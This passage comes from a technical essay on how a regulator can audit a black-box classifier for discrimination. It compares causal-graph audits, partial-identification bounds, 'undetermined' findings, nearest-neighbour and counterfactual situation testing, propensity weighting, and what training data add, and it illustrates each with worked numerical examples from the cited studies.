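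The intervals for these rates are very narrow. For gradient boosting, the first rate and both ends of its interval are 28.8%. The intervals leave out the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people. Even if all 1,230 people in the test set had counted towards that rate, the usual margin of error would be about 2.5 points either way.

On the Adult census data, the researchers predicted, without using sex, whether people earned more than $50,000. With no constraints on the graph, the audit suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. When they required sex, age, race and native country to come before education, work and marriage, the audit found, with high confidence, discrimination against women, but the entropy rose from 0.496 to 0.666. Entropy can rise because a constraint may remove nonsensical arrows that the algorithm had drawn with high confidence, such as one from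 marital status to sex. An agency should therefore look at the intervals as well as the entropy.

The Adult results are less thorough than the others because they come from 10 resamples instead of 100. The paper also reports 29 different equivalence classes from those 10 resamples, which is impossible, since each resample produces only one.

The agency in Xu and colleagues' example could not run this method as published, because the method learns the graphs and fits the equations from the training data. A public survey could replace those data if it recorded the same variables for a similar population. Without any individual records, the agency can still list the arrows it is unsure about and repeat its audit with each alternative. In the earlier example of 40-year-olds with degrees, the gap was 25 points when the auditor averaged over suburbs and 10 points when the suburb stayed fixed. If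 the agency doesn't know whether suburb affects salary, it can report both figures. The classifier fails either way at a threshold of 5 points, but at a threshold of 15 the result depends on whether the graph includes that arrow.

### Bounds for effects that data cannot determine

Even the correct graph may not determine an effect. Suppose 60% of white workers and 40% of black workers earn a high salary, and nothing confounds race and salary. The agency wants to know what share of workers would earn a high salary if they were white but a low one if they were black. If being black never helps anyone, the answer is 20%. But it could be as high as 60% if being black helps some workers and hurts others, and everyone who would earn a high salary if black would earn a low one if white. More data on these rates would not narrow the range. The interval from 20% to 60% is a bound, and calculating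 one is called partial identification. This bound is wide but useful because it excludes zero.

Hidden causes make such problems more common, as in the earlier example where talent affected both degrees and salaries. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, by Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, presents a general way to calculate intervals in these cases. It first learns a set of possible graphs that may include hidden causes, and discards those that conflict with background knowledge. For each remaining graph, a sampling program searches for structural equations that could have produced the data:

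1. It gives every person a random value of the hidden cause and chooses random equations that fit the records.
2. It draws a new hidden value for each person from those that are compatible with the person's record.
3. It chooses new equations to match, and updates its estimate of how common each hidden value is.
4. It calculates the effect of interest under those equations, then returns to step 2.

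The program discards the early rounds and reports the middle 95% of the remaining results. A hidden cause could take any number of values, but the paper proves that a limited number is enough to reproduce both the data and the effect. For a hidden cause connected to four yes-or-no variables, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough.

This interval leaves out the most extreme 5% of the sampled answers, so it isn't a strict bound, which would contain every answer that the data allow. Its width also depends on how the program chooses equations at random. An interval that excludes zero therefore doesn't prove that a zero effect is incompatible with the data. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

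### How wide the intervals are in practice

Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, the commercial score that predicts reoffending in the Broward County records. They measured effects on the probability of a high-risk score, meaning one above 5 out of 10. The intervals in their summary of results, in percentage points, are:

| Protected attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
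|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0, fixed by the graph | 0, fixed by the graph | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Age | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Sex | 0, fixed by the graph | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

Three of the six estimated intervals exclude zero. The direct effect of age here is the effect on people over 30 if they were under 30, while the indirect effect is for a change in the opposite direction. Both age results are fragile, because elsewhere the paper reports intervals that include zero, from −23.5 to 0.1 for the direct effect and roughly −10 to 10 for the indirect effect. Different starting points may explain part of the discrepancy.

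The interval for race is narrow because the chosen graph contains no path along the arrows from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects must therefore be zero, and the spurious effect must equal the whole observed gap of 25.4 points. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in estimating that gap. The absence of an effect of race on the score is therefore an assumption built into the graph rather than a finding from the data.

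According to this graph, COMPAS meets Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness for race. Yet Valério and colleagues found that changing race would change more than a quarter of the predictions for some groups in the same court records. They audited their own models rather than the COMPAS score, but the two analyses also differ on whether race affects a person's criminal record. Valério and colleagues put race first in the causal order and allow no hidden causes, so they must treat any link between race and criminal record as an effect of race. Rho and colleagues allow hidden causes, such as where a person lives, and attribute the whole link to them. However, their paper's explanation of the standard fairness model suggests that a judge's racial bias could affect a defendant's record, which is a reason to doubt that hidden causes explain the whole link.

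An auditor who can query a classifier needs bounds less often than Rho and colleagues did, since they had only a file of scores. The auditor's remaining uncertainty is about how race affects the inputs.

The agency could also ask how much hidden confounding would overturn its verdict. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) keeps the graph fixed, assumes a certain amount of confounding between two variables, and calculates the worst-case change in counterfactual fairness. The agency could then report that its finding holds unless, for example, talent affects education and pay more strongly than a stated amount. It would still have to judge whether an effect that strong is realistic, because no test can establish that hidden confounding is absent.

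### Learning a graph from the predictions

Sometimes an auditor can't edit the inputs in a meaningful way. An image classifier reads pixels, for example, but the auditor wants to know whether it responds to skin colour. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, learn a graph whose variables are the predictions and a set of features that people can understand. They assume only that a prediction can't cause a feature of the image, and they allow any of the variables to share hidden causes. The graph can contain three kinds of link between a feature and the prediction:

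| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → prediction | The feature is a cause of the prediction |
| feature ↔ prediction | A hidden cause affects both, and the feature is not a cause |
| feature ○→ prediction | The feature is a cause, or a hidden cause affects both, or both are true |

In a simulation, the researchers trained a neural network on 5,000 images of shapes to predict a behaviour that depended on vertical bars and circles. Images with circles were also more likely to contain rectangles, so rectangles were correlated with the predictions without causing them. The researchers left circles out of the list of features, which made circles a hidden cause. The learned graph correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause and linked rectangles to the prediction only through a hidden cause. The test is realistic because an auditor's list of features will rarely be complete.

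They also applied the method to networks that classify birds and detect pneumonia. Across repeated samples, the most stable causes were wing shape and wing pattern for the bird predictions and three lung conditions for the pneumonia predictions. These results are plausible, but nobody knows the true causes, and the pneumonia experiment used only 239 X-rays.

The method needs only the predictions and the features, so an auditor could use it on a company's decision log without querying the model. But the log would have to represent the people the company scores. In a file of complaints, race and the prediction may be related only because of who complains. An arrow from race to the prediction also wouldn't show whether the effect is direct or runs through other features. Sani and colleagues note that if the data can't rule out hidden causes anywhere, only negative conclusions are possible.

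An agency that can change the feature and repeat the query should do so. The paper describes a case in which Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun". When users recoloured the skin to look lighter, the label changed to "monocular".

### "Undetermined" as an audit result

Regulators usually want an audit to end in a pass or a fail. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, argue that auditors should also be able to report that the evidence is inconclusive. They worry that a technical finding loses its qualifications as it moves through an organisation. For example, "We found no path from race to salary in this graph" can become the much stronger claim that "race does not affect salary".

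Their proposal requires auditors to disclose the assumptions that could change the result, let others challenge it with reasonable alternative graphs, accept "undetermined" as a legitimate finding, and match the strength of any action to the strength of the evidence. Auditors would also fill in a "Causal Card" to keep the conditions attached to the finding. The card lists the claim, the graphs considered, the assumptions and omissions, and the action taken, and rates the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved.

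Zanna and colleagues demonstrate the problem by running three standard algorithms on the Adult census data:

| Algorithm | Paths to salary |
|---|---|
| PC | A direct arrow from sex, and several indirect paths through variables such as marital status and working hours |
| GES | A direct arrow from sex, but no path from race |
| FCI, which allows hidden causes | A fully directed path from marital status only; the links from race, sex and age remain unresolved |

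Each protected attribute lacks a path to salary in at least one of the three graphs, so the card rates the claim "assumption-sensitive / unresolved". An auditor who had run only GES might have reported that race has no effect on salary.

The demonstration probably understates how much an auditor can know. The algorithms learnt their graphs from the data, whereas Valério and colleagues reached a clear verdict on sex in the same dataset by adding an order of events that few people would dispute. Disagreement between algorithms is a reason to add such knowledge before giving up. Zanna and colleagues accept that evidence and theory can rule out weak alternatives, but they offer no general rule for deciding which graphs are plausible enough to consider.

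A company could also exploit this option by proposing one alternative graph after another until every finding looked unresolved. Zanna and colleagues recognise that organisations may emphasise uncertainty when it helps them avoid responsibility. They suggest that doubt about a serious harm can justify precautions rather than inaction, and that an undetermined finding should state what evidence would resolve it. They have not yet tested whether the cards change what auditors or managers do.

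Rating each claim separately is more useful than calling the whole system "undetermined". In the manual jobs example, the agency can state with certainty that the classifier ignores disability and gives manual workers a lower chance of approval. With a representative sample, the agency can also state that disabled applicants have a lower chance on average. Only the claim that disability causes this difference is undetermined. A regulator may be able to act on the other findings, since indirect discrimination in EU law need not depend on that claim.

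### A graph that states policy

Treating the graph as a rule instead of a theory avoids much of this uncertainty. Xu and colleagues use a causal graph "to represent the regulatory policy". On this reading, an arrow from education to salary means that the regulator accepts education as a reason for unequal pay, and a missing arrow from suburb to salary means that it doesn't accept suburb, whatever role suburb plays in the labour market. Data can't refute a rule, so the agency doesn't have to choose between equivalent graphs or search for hidden causes. A company would also know in advance which differences it had to justify.

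If the list of attributes held fixed comes from policy, auditors can no longer claim to measure the effect of race. Xu and colleagues' theorem supports that claim only if those attributes include all the real direct causes of the outcome. The comparison still shows whether black and white people with the same permitted attributes receive different predictions. That finding is about compliance, and it may not satisfy a court that asks whether race caused the difference.

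An audit can also give odd verdicts when the policy doesn't match the facts. In the earlier example of hidden talent, race had no direct effect on salary, yet black graduates were 50 points more likely to earn a high one. If the policy permits only education as a reason for a difference, a classifier that reproduced that gap would fail the audit for disadvantaging white graduates. The regulator could defend that result by saying that companies must justify any other reason, but it could not say that employers had discriminated. The audit could also miss discrimination if an attribute that the policy permits already reflects it.

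A policy also can't supply the numbers needed for the unbiased situation test and counterfactual records. A regulator can decree that suburb is not a legitimate reason for unequal pay, but can't decree what share of black graduates live in each suburb or how much lower Bob's income would have been if he were an immigrant. The policy reading therefore works best for tests where the auditor only needs to know which inputs to hold fixed.

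## Comparing a person with similar people who were also scored

An auditor can also hold the chosen inputs fixed by finding real people who match on them. If a lender refuses a black applicant, the auditor can compare how often it refused similar black applicants and similar white ones. *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) turned this idea into an algorithm, modelled on paired testers who apply for the same job. Every record describes a real person, so the comparison avoids odd combinations such as a woman recorded as a "husband".

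For each complainant, the auditor:

1. finds the k most similar people in her own group and the k most similar people in the other group;
2. calculates the share of each set that the lender refused, p₁ for her own group and p₂ for the other;
3. subtracts one from the other to get Δp = p₁ − p₂;
4. flags the case if Δp exceeds a tolerance τ, which is often zero.

The usual measure of similarity is an average distance over all the inputs except the protected attribute. For a category such as suburb, the distance is 0 if two people match and 1 if they don't. For a number such as age, it is the difference between the two values divided by the range in the file. Suppose the inputs are education, suburb and age, and ages run from 20 to 70. A 40-year-old and a 70-year-old with the same education and suburb are (0 + 0 + 30/50)/3 = 0.2 apart. Two 40-year-olds with the same education but different suburbs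 are (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.33 apart, so the 70-year-old counts as the closer match. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes the need for a distance function as a drawback of such tests, and reports that Lenders and Calders learn a weight for each input from data instead. Past decisions can show which inputs matter to the lender, but not which inputs are legitimate reasons for a decision.

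With only k people in each set, a gap can arise by chance. Alvarez and Ruggieri give a one-sided lower bound for Δp:

Δp − z√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/k)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. The gap is statistically significant if the bound is above τ. Suppose k is 15, and the lender refused 9 of the similar black applicants and 4 of the similar white ones. Then p₁ = 0.60, p₂ = 0.27 and Δp = 0.33. The bound is 0.33 − 1.645 × 0.17, or about 0.05, so the gap is significant if τ is zero.

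That result is fragile, because with 8 refusals instead of 9 the bound falls to −0.02. The formula is also an approximation that works best in large samples. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.07 for 9 and 4 refusals, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The approximation fails when all the decisions within each set are the same. If k is 1, and the lender refused the one black neighbour and approved the one white neighbour, the bound is 1, which implies certainty from data on only two people.

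Testing everyone in a file can also produce false alarms. At this confidence level, 1,000 tests could give about 50 significant results by chance. Because people with similar records share neighbours, these false alarms would tend to cluster and look like a pattern.

### Decided cases instead of training data

Earlier methods of this kind need a set of decided cases, meaning records that show each person's group, the inputs to compare and a decision. Xu and colleagues say these methods need the training data, which would prevent an outside agency from using them, but the company's training data is only one possible set of decided cases. Alvarez and Ruggieri also accept a file of decisions that the model has made, and Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, allow the decision maker to be "human or automated". An agency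 can therefore create its own decided cases by sending each test record to the classifier once and saving its decision.

The company's training data records Y, so using it would test for discrimination in the salaries employers paid. The agency wants to audit Ŷ, which it gets by having the classifier label test records. These labels are therefore better for the audit than the training labels, although the agency's records may be a worse sample of people.

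### Choosing which similarities count

In the two-suburb example, where suburb alone decides the prediction, matching on every input repeats the flip test's error. It compares people only within a suburb, so Δp is zero. If the auditor ignores suburb, all six people are equally similar because they have the same education. The classifier gives the unfavourable prediction to two of the three black people and one of the three white people, so Δp is 33 percentage points.

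The unbiased situation test gives the same gap when its weights are correct. The neighbour test needs no census table, because the records show how many people of each race live in each suburb. But it gives the right answer only if, among people with the same education and age, the file includes realistic proportions from each suburb.

In *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (2016), Zhang, Wu and Wu use a causal graph to decide who counts as similar. Their causal situation test measures the distance between two people using the graph's structure and how strongly each attribute affects the decision. An attribute with no effect on the decision, such as reading glasses in the salary example, should not make two people count as less similar.

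Zhang and colleagues designed the test for historical decisions, so an agency that applies it to a classifier has to choose between two graphs. A graph of Ŷ would keep suburb in the distance and hide the 33-point gap. The agency's policy graph, which describes Y, would leave only education and age in the distance. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2019), in *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers*, also let the auditor choose what to compare, and in their loan example the auditor may leave out ZIP code even though the classifier uses it.

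### Weighting the neighbours

Neighbours are rarely identical, so the remaining differences between the two sets may explain some of the gap. Qureshi and colleagues adjust for this with a propensity score, e, the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics belongs to the protected group. They weight each neighbour from the other group in proportion to e/(1 − e), so people who resemble the protected group count for more.

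In their example, a woman received an unfavourable decision. Unlike Luong and colleagues, they take the 15 nearest people of either sex. These are seven women, four of whom received an unfavourable decision, and eight men, three of whom did. Without weights, the gap is 4/7 − 3/8, or 19.6 points. The weights can change it greatly:

| Propensity score of the five men with favourable decisions | Weight of each | Weighted share of unfavourable decisions among men | Gap |
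|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3/8 = 37.5% | 19.6 points against women |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3/23 = 13.0% | 44.1 points against women |
| 0 | 0 | 3/3 = 100% | 42.9 points in favour of women |

The other three men have a score of 0.5 throughout. The same 15 people can therefore lead to opposite verdicts, depending on which model estimates the scores.

To choose variables for that model, Qureshi and colleagues shortlist those that correlate strongly with both the protected attribute and the decision, remove near-perfect proxies, and leave the final choice to an expert. Suburb correlates with both race and salary, so it could easily be shortlisted even though it is a collider. Zhang and Wu (2017), in *Anti-discrimination learning*, warn that propensity scores can increase bias, and that nobody can tell whether the variables are suitable without knowing the causal structure. An agency with a causal graph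 could use it to choose the variables.

After calculating a gap for each person, Qureshi and colleagues fit a regression tree to describe who is worst affected. In the Adult census data, where the decision is whether someone earned more than $50,000, the average gap was 20.2 points against women not living with a husband, and 27.4 points against the subgroup in clerical jobs. Women living with a husband had an advantage of 1.2 points. These figures describe incomes, but an agency could apply the same step to a classifier's answers to decide whose complaints to investigate first.

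### Comparing a woman with men like her counterfactual record

A test that matches on salary compares a woman who earns 35,000 with men who earn 35,000. Alvarez and Ruggieri object that this treats her salary as unrelated to her gender. If women have to make more effort than men to reach a given salary, men with the same salary are not a fair comparison for her.

Counterfactual situation testing still compares the complainant with similar women, but looks for men who resemble her counterfactual record. In the loan example, the auditor looks for women whose salary and balance are close to the complainant's own 35,000 and 7,048, and men whose salary and balance are close to her counterfactual 50,796 and 13,852, then calculates Δp as before. The method requires decided cases, structural equations and access to the model.

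The example shows how the comparison works, but it is not a case of discrimination. The simulated bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance exceeds 225,000. The woman scores 70,240 and her male counterpart scores 120,056, so the bank refuses both, and it would also refuse men similar to him.

Counterfactual situation testing changes the results for women closer to the cut-off. Alvarez and Ruggieri simulated 5,000 applicants, including 1,712 women, and gave women lower salaries and balances. The bank's rule does not use gender, but the published figures imply that it approved about 39% of women and 61% of men. With k = 15, the method flagged 233 women whom the older test did not. The table gives averages for these women's comparison groups.

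| Comparison group | Salary | Balance | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women similar to the complainant | 86,332 | 24,734 | 92% |
| Men similar to the complainant | 85,911 | 24,790 | 99% |
| Men similar to her counterfactual record | 96,898 | 28,677 | 5% |

The bank treats men and women with the same finances alike, so the older test detects no discrimination. But the bank approves almost all the men whose finances match what these women would have had as men, according to the equations.

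### What the counts show

Alvarez and Ruggieri also invented an admissions rule and tested it on 21,790 real law school applicants. The rule combines college grades with an entrance exam score and admits 2.3% of applicants. The table shows how many cases each method flagged, with the number of statistically significant cases in brackets.

| Claim | k | Nearest-neighbour test | Counterfactual situation testing |
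|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, gender | 15 | 55 (44) | 288 (272) |
| Loans, gender | 250 | 204 (148) | 534 (519) |
| Law school, race | 15 | 33 (28) | 256 (244) |
| Law school, race | 250 | 78 (61) | 503 (494) |
| Law school, gender | 15 | 77 (57) | 78 (43) |
| Law school, gender | 250 | 484 (366) | 493 (341) |

Counterfactual situation testing flagged more cases in every row, but that does not make it more accurate. The equations give each female loan applicant a richer male counterpart, so the bank is more likely to approve the men similar to him. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that in a setting known to be biased, the test can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They treat a flagged case as initial evidence, which the bank can answer by showing that it needs to consider salary and balance.

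The results for gender at the law school support this reading. In Kusner and colleagues' equations for the same survey, sex has almost no effect, so a woman's counterfactual record is almost the same as her own. The two methods therefore flag similar numbers of cases, and the older test found more significant ones at k = 15 and k = 250.

The loan results also show false alarms in the older test. The bank's rule ignores gender, so a flip test would find no cases, yet the nearest-neighbour test flagged 55 women because their neighbours were not close enough matches. In those 55 cases, the women's average finances give a score of about 224,800, just below the bank's cut-off of 225,000, and the men's give about 227,900, just above it. Exact matches were scarce partly because the simulated men's salaries come only in multiples of 10,000. The same test flagged 45 women as receiving better treatment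 than similar men, which also suggests imperfect matching rather than a real preference.

Raising k makes this worse, because the auditor has to include less similar people. As the sets grow to include everyone in both groups, Δp approaches the overall gap in refusal rates, about 21 points in the loan data, and every woman gets the same result. The older test's rise from 55 cases to 204 therefore reflects poorer matches, not greater sensitivity.

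### When the complainant's own result would not change

Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that comparing neighbours can reveal discrimination even when the complainant and her counterfactual record get the same decision. Suppose a bank refuses both a woman and her male counterpart, but he scores just below the cut-off and she scores far below it. The bank will have refused almost all the women near her and approved many of the men near him, so Δp will be large.

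To compare their method with counterfactual fairness, they added the complainant to her comparison set and her counterpart to his, which gave each set 16 members. In the loan data, 376 refused women had a counterpart whom the bank would approve. The enlarged test flagged all of them and 44 other women, 31 of them significantly. These 44 cases do not fit the argument above. The bank approved every man in their comparison sets, including the counterparts. It must therefore have approved the 44 women too, because any it had refused would have been among the 376.

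The finding is therefore about the women in these sets other than the woman at the centre. On average, the bank refused about a third of the women in each set, but the 44 women at the centre all got their loans. An agency looking for patterns may want to know about such cases, but it should not list these 44 women as people who lost a loan through discrimination. The bank's rule is also not counterfactually fair under Kusner and colleagues' definition, which covers every applicant, because 376 decisions would change. The experiment shows that a model can pass a fairness test for one person and fail it for people similar to her.

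The neighbours can also weaken a finding about the complainant. For one woman in the loan data, the bank would approve the counterpart but refused all 16 women and the 15 men nearest to him, so Δp is only 1/16 and the lower bound is −0.04. An auditor who can query the model knows that it would approve the counterpart, so the bound does not measure doubt about that answer. It may still be a useful warning, because the counterpart is so close to the cut-off that a small error in the structural equations could change his result.

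### Claims based on race and gender together

A non-white woman might claim discrimination because of her race, her gender, or the combination of the two. Alvarez and Ruggieri use the law school data to compare two ways of testing her claim. For "multiple" discrimination, they test race and gender separately and require a gap on both, each significant at the 2.5% level instead of 5%. For "intersectional" discrimination, they treat being a non-white woman as a single attribute and compare her with everyone else.

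With k = 15, counterfactual situation testing flagged 8 of about 1,830 non-white women for multiple discrimination, and 4 of those results were statistically significant. It flagged 130 for intersectional discrimination, including the same 8, and all 130 results were statistically significant. Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that the law should recognise intersectional claims separately, because a test that requires proof on each ground misses most of them.

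The results for the other 122 women show why they failed the first test. The shares below are averages.

| Attribute changed | Refused among similar people in her group | Refused in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 96% | 94% |
| Race | 93% | 23% |
| Both, as one attribute | 93% | 1% |

The average gap was 70 points for race but only 2 for gender, so most of these women could probably have succeeded with a claim based on race alone. The experiment is good evidence against requiring proof of discrimination on every ground, but weaker evidence of a harm specific to non-white women, because the admissions rule uses only grades and exam scores, and race accounts for most of the gap. To detect such a harm, an auditor would have to check whether the combined gap is larger than the separate effects of race and gender can explain.

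### Small and one-sided files

All these tests need people from both groups with similar characteristics, a condition called common support. Gitiaux and Rangwala assume it holds, but note that a sample will almost never contain two people from different groups with exactly the same features. The salary example has 12,000 combinations of race, education, age and suburb, so a file of 1,000 records would leave at least 11,000 of them empty.

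In a small file, the nearest neighbours may not be very similar to the complainant. Suppose the agency has records for 60 black people and 20 white people. With k = 15, every complainant's neighbours would include three quarters of the white people, whatever her age or education. Reducing k to 5 gives closer matches but much less certainty. If the classifier refused three of the five black neighbours and one of the five white ones, the gap would be 0.40, but its lower bound would be −0.07.

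Alvarez and Ruggieri, like Qureshi and colleagues, let the auditor set a maximum distance for neighbours. People with too few neighbours within that distance then get no verdict, and the agency should report how many there are. Qureshi and colleagues instead replace the missing rate with one from the whole file. For a missing comparison group, their paper specifies the share of favourable decisions, although p₂ is a share of unfavourable ones. Suppose a lender refuses 75% of all applicants, and a woman's 15 neighbours are all women, 12 of whom it refused. The published rule sets the men's refusal rate at 25% and gives a gap of 55 points. Using the overall refusal rate would give a gap of 5 points, but neither figure compares her with similar men.

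Propensity scores have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. A man with a score of 0.5 has a weight of 1, but a man with a score of 0.99 has a weight of 99. If seven men in a set have a weight of 1 and the eighth has a weight of 99, the decision about the eighth determines 93% of the result. Gitiaux and Rangwala avoid such large weights because the weights make estimates from small samples too variable. They balance the two groups with a different method, and look for subgroups with large disparities instead of judging each person separately. In Broward County, they found that African-American defendants with little criminal history were three times as likely as similar defendants of other races to receive a high-risk score for violent reoffending.

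Using records from complaints biases the comparison in a way that better matching cannot fix. Suppose a classifier refuses 40% of both black and white applicants with the same education and age, but only people it refused complain. If the agency compares black complainants with white people from a general survey, it will find refusal rates of 100% and 40%, a false gap of 60 points. If all its records come from complainants, both rates will be 100%, and the gap will be zero even if the classifier refuses black applicants twice as often. Sending the records to the classifier again only reproduces the same refusals. The flip test avoids this bias when applied to a single record, because it compares the record with an edited copy of itself.

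## What training data or a representative sample would add

If an agency could get more than a file of complaints, it would have to decide what to ask for. The table lists what each method described so far requires.

| Method | Queries | A as an input | Causal graph | Structural equations | Population sample | Training data | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-flip test | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Whether the A field changes the answer for one record |
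| Flip test with permitted inputs restored | Yes | No | No | The company's rule for computing inputs | No | No | Whether A changes the decision for one applicant |
| Statistical proxy check | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Whether unpermitted inputs reveal A |
| Unbiased situation test, correct weights | Yes | No | Causes of Y only | No | Detailed public statistics | No | Gap between groups with the same permitted attributes |
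| Counterfactual record | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Usually, to fit the equations | No | Whether one person's answer would change |
| Direct, indirect and spurious effects | Yes | No | Confounders and mediators | No | Yes | No | How much of a group gap each route explains |
| Audit over many graphs | Yes | No | Constraints only | Fitted for each graph | Yes | As published | A range of switch rates |
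| Nearest-neighbour test | One per record | No | Optional | No | Yes | No | Difference in refusal rates among similar people |
| Counterfactual situation testing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The same difference, with comparators like the counterfactual record |

Only the audit over many graphs uses the company's training data, and a public survey could replace those data. The need for a population sample is a more common obstacle. Training data describe past cases and include the outcome, Y, while a population sample describes the people the company scores now.

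### A file with too many or too few cases of discrimination

Xu and colleagues used their simulated audit of census records to test what happens when the agency's records are unrepresentative. They drew three sets of records, each about 1% of the population, and over- or under-sampled the people who had experienced discrimination. These people made up about 15% of the whole population. They then compared the unbiased situation test with a data-based audit, which leaves out suburb and relies on the records alone.

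| Classifier and measure | Data-based: set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Unbiased test: set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, recall | 39.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% | 89.0% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Support vector machine, precision | 77.8% | 71.2% | 56.4% | 82.5% | 76.0% | 67.7% |
| Neural network, recall | 46.1% | 45.7% | 39.4% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 69.4% |
| Neural network, precision | 80.6% | 73.6% | 60.0% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 90.1% |

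The gap in recall was smaller for the decision tree, where recall was 58% to 61% with the data-based audit and about 72% with the unbiased test. For the random forest, precision fell from 78.9% to 61.2% with the data-based audit and from 97.3% to 94.2% with the unbiased test.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the data-based audit deteriorates when the share of discrimination cases departs from 15%, while the unbiased test performs about as well as before. The unbiased test's recall did stay about the same, but its precision on the support vector machine fell by almost 15 points. Precision falls when a file contains a smaller share of real cases, even if the test treats each record the same way. If the share dropped from 20% to 10%, precision would fall from 82.5% to 67.7%, which is the reported figure. The same calculation comes within a point of the results for the random forest and the neural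 network, and it implies that the share in set 2 is close to 15%.

The data-based audit's recall was no better in set 2. If that set did have about the right share of discrimination cases, biased selection cannot be the main reason for the audit's poor recall. The small number of records of black people is a likelier reason. Black people make up 10% of the population, so a set of 464 records contains about 47. The four causes of salary in the experiment have 24 possible combinations, which leaves an average of about two black people in each.

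### Whether the comparison is fair

The unbiased test also had outside statistics on the share of people in each suburb, which the data-based audit lacked. Suburb was fictional in this experiment, so those shares must have come from the simulated population and would have been exact. A real census would be less reliable.

A fairer experiment would give both methods the same statistics, and their results would then be almost the same. A classifier gives the same output for every record with the same inputs, so an unrepresentative file can distort only how common each combination of race, education, age and suburb seems, not the classifier's output for that combination.

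In the earlier example of 40-year-olds with degrees, a quarter of the black people lived in North, and the gap was 25 percentage points. If only 10% of the black graduates in the agency's file live in North, their average chance of a high salary falls from 37.5% to 33%. The gap becomes 29.5 points, provided the file has the right shares for white people. Reweighting the file so that North residents make up a quarter of the black graduates brings the gap back to 25 points.

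The unbiased test does the same calculation, but it can also query the classifier on combinations missing from the file, which is an advantage when each group has only two black people. But most of the protection against biased selection comes from the outside statistics, and an agency that had them could use them to correct its own file too.

### Splitting a gap between the data and the classifier

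With the training data, an agency can find out whether a classifier learnt a disparity or introduced it. *Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* proves that, for the records in the training data,

gap in predictions = gap in recorded outcomes + error bias.

The error bias is (FP₁ − FN₁) − (FP₀ − FN₀), where FP is the share of a group that wrongly gets the favourable prediction, FN is the share that wrongly gets the unfavourable one, and the subscript is the value of A. FP and FN are shares of the whole group, whereas the error rates in equalised odds are shares of the people with a particular true outcome.

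Suppose a company's training data and its classifier's predictions give these figures:

| Group | Earn more than $50,000 | Wrongly predicted to | Wrongly predicted not to | Predicted to earn more than $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 8% | 3% | 55% |
| Black | 40% | 4% | 7% | 37% |

The gap in predictions between white and black people is 18 points. The recorded salaries already had a gap of 10 points, and the classifier's errors added the other 8 by favouring white people by 5 points and disadvantaging black people by 3.

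The equation is simple accounting, so it holds for any file that contains A, Y and Ŷ, whatever the causal graph. The paper needs three assumptions to interpret the gaps as discrimination:

- The graph has no cycles and no hidden common causes.
- Every effect of A on the outcome counts as discrimination, including effects through other variables.
- Nothing in the graph causes A, and the outcome has no effects.

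The salary example breaks the second assumption, because the agency permits education as a reason for unequal pay, and the third, because suburb is an effect of salary. The agency can get around the second by doing the accounting separately for people with the same education and age. The paper describes the third as easy to relax.

This accounting does not explain the ten points. Employers may have underpaid black workers, or the company may have collected data on an unrepresentative sample of workers. To distinguish these explanations, the agency would need both a causal analysis of the salaries and information about how the company collected its data.

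### From the training records to future applicants

The company will use the classifier on other people, so the paper also limits how far the gap among them can exceed the gap in the training records. If the company chose from H possible classifiers, the probability that it is more than t larger is at most

4H² × exp(−n₁n₀t²/n),

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups and n is their total. The guarantee applies only if the future applicants come from the same population as the training data.

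The formula includes H because the company chose its classifier after seeing these records, so the classifier may fit them unusually well. Suppose the groups are equally large and the agency wants 95% confidence that the excess is no more than 5 points. If the company chose from only 1,000 possible classifiers, this takes about 29,000 training records. With a fresh sample that played no part in the choice, the formula no longer needs H, and about 7,000 records are enough. Real companies choose from far more than 1,000 classifiers, which makes training data inefficient for estimating the size of a gap among new applicants, though they are good for tracing its source.

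The training data could also mislead an agency if the company had altered them to remove discrimination. The paper tests this with a simulated population modelled on the Adult census data, in which men are 13 percentage points more likely than women to have a high income. The table gives average results for decision trees trained on 10,000 records. With unaltered training data, the gap in predictions between men and women was 13.8 percentage points.

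| What the company changes | Gap in the altered training data | Gap in predictions for the population |
|---|---|---|
| Some recorded incomes | 0.02 points | 6.1 points |
| Some recorded incomes, then some of the classifier's predictions | 0.02 points | 1.3 points |
| Other inputs, then some of the classifier's predictions | 0.1 points | 10.7 points |

Changing recorded incomes almost eliminated the gap in the training data, but the tree's errors still produced a gap of 6.1 points. Changing the inputs worked worst, because the tree learnt from altered records but then had to classify real people from unaltered ones. An agency that gets training data should therefore also ask for the original version, and it still has to query the classifier.

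### Finding more failures is not measuring how common they are

Training data can also help an auditor search for records where the classifier's answer changes with A. CausalFT, Du and Chen's search tool, applies the LiNGAM algorithm to the training data to find the input most closely tied to A, then uses that input to guide its search.

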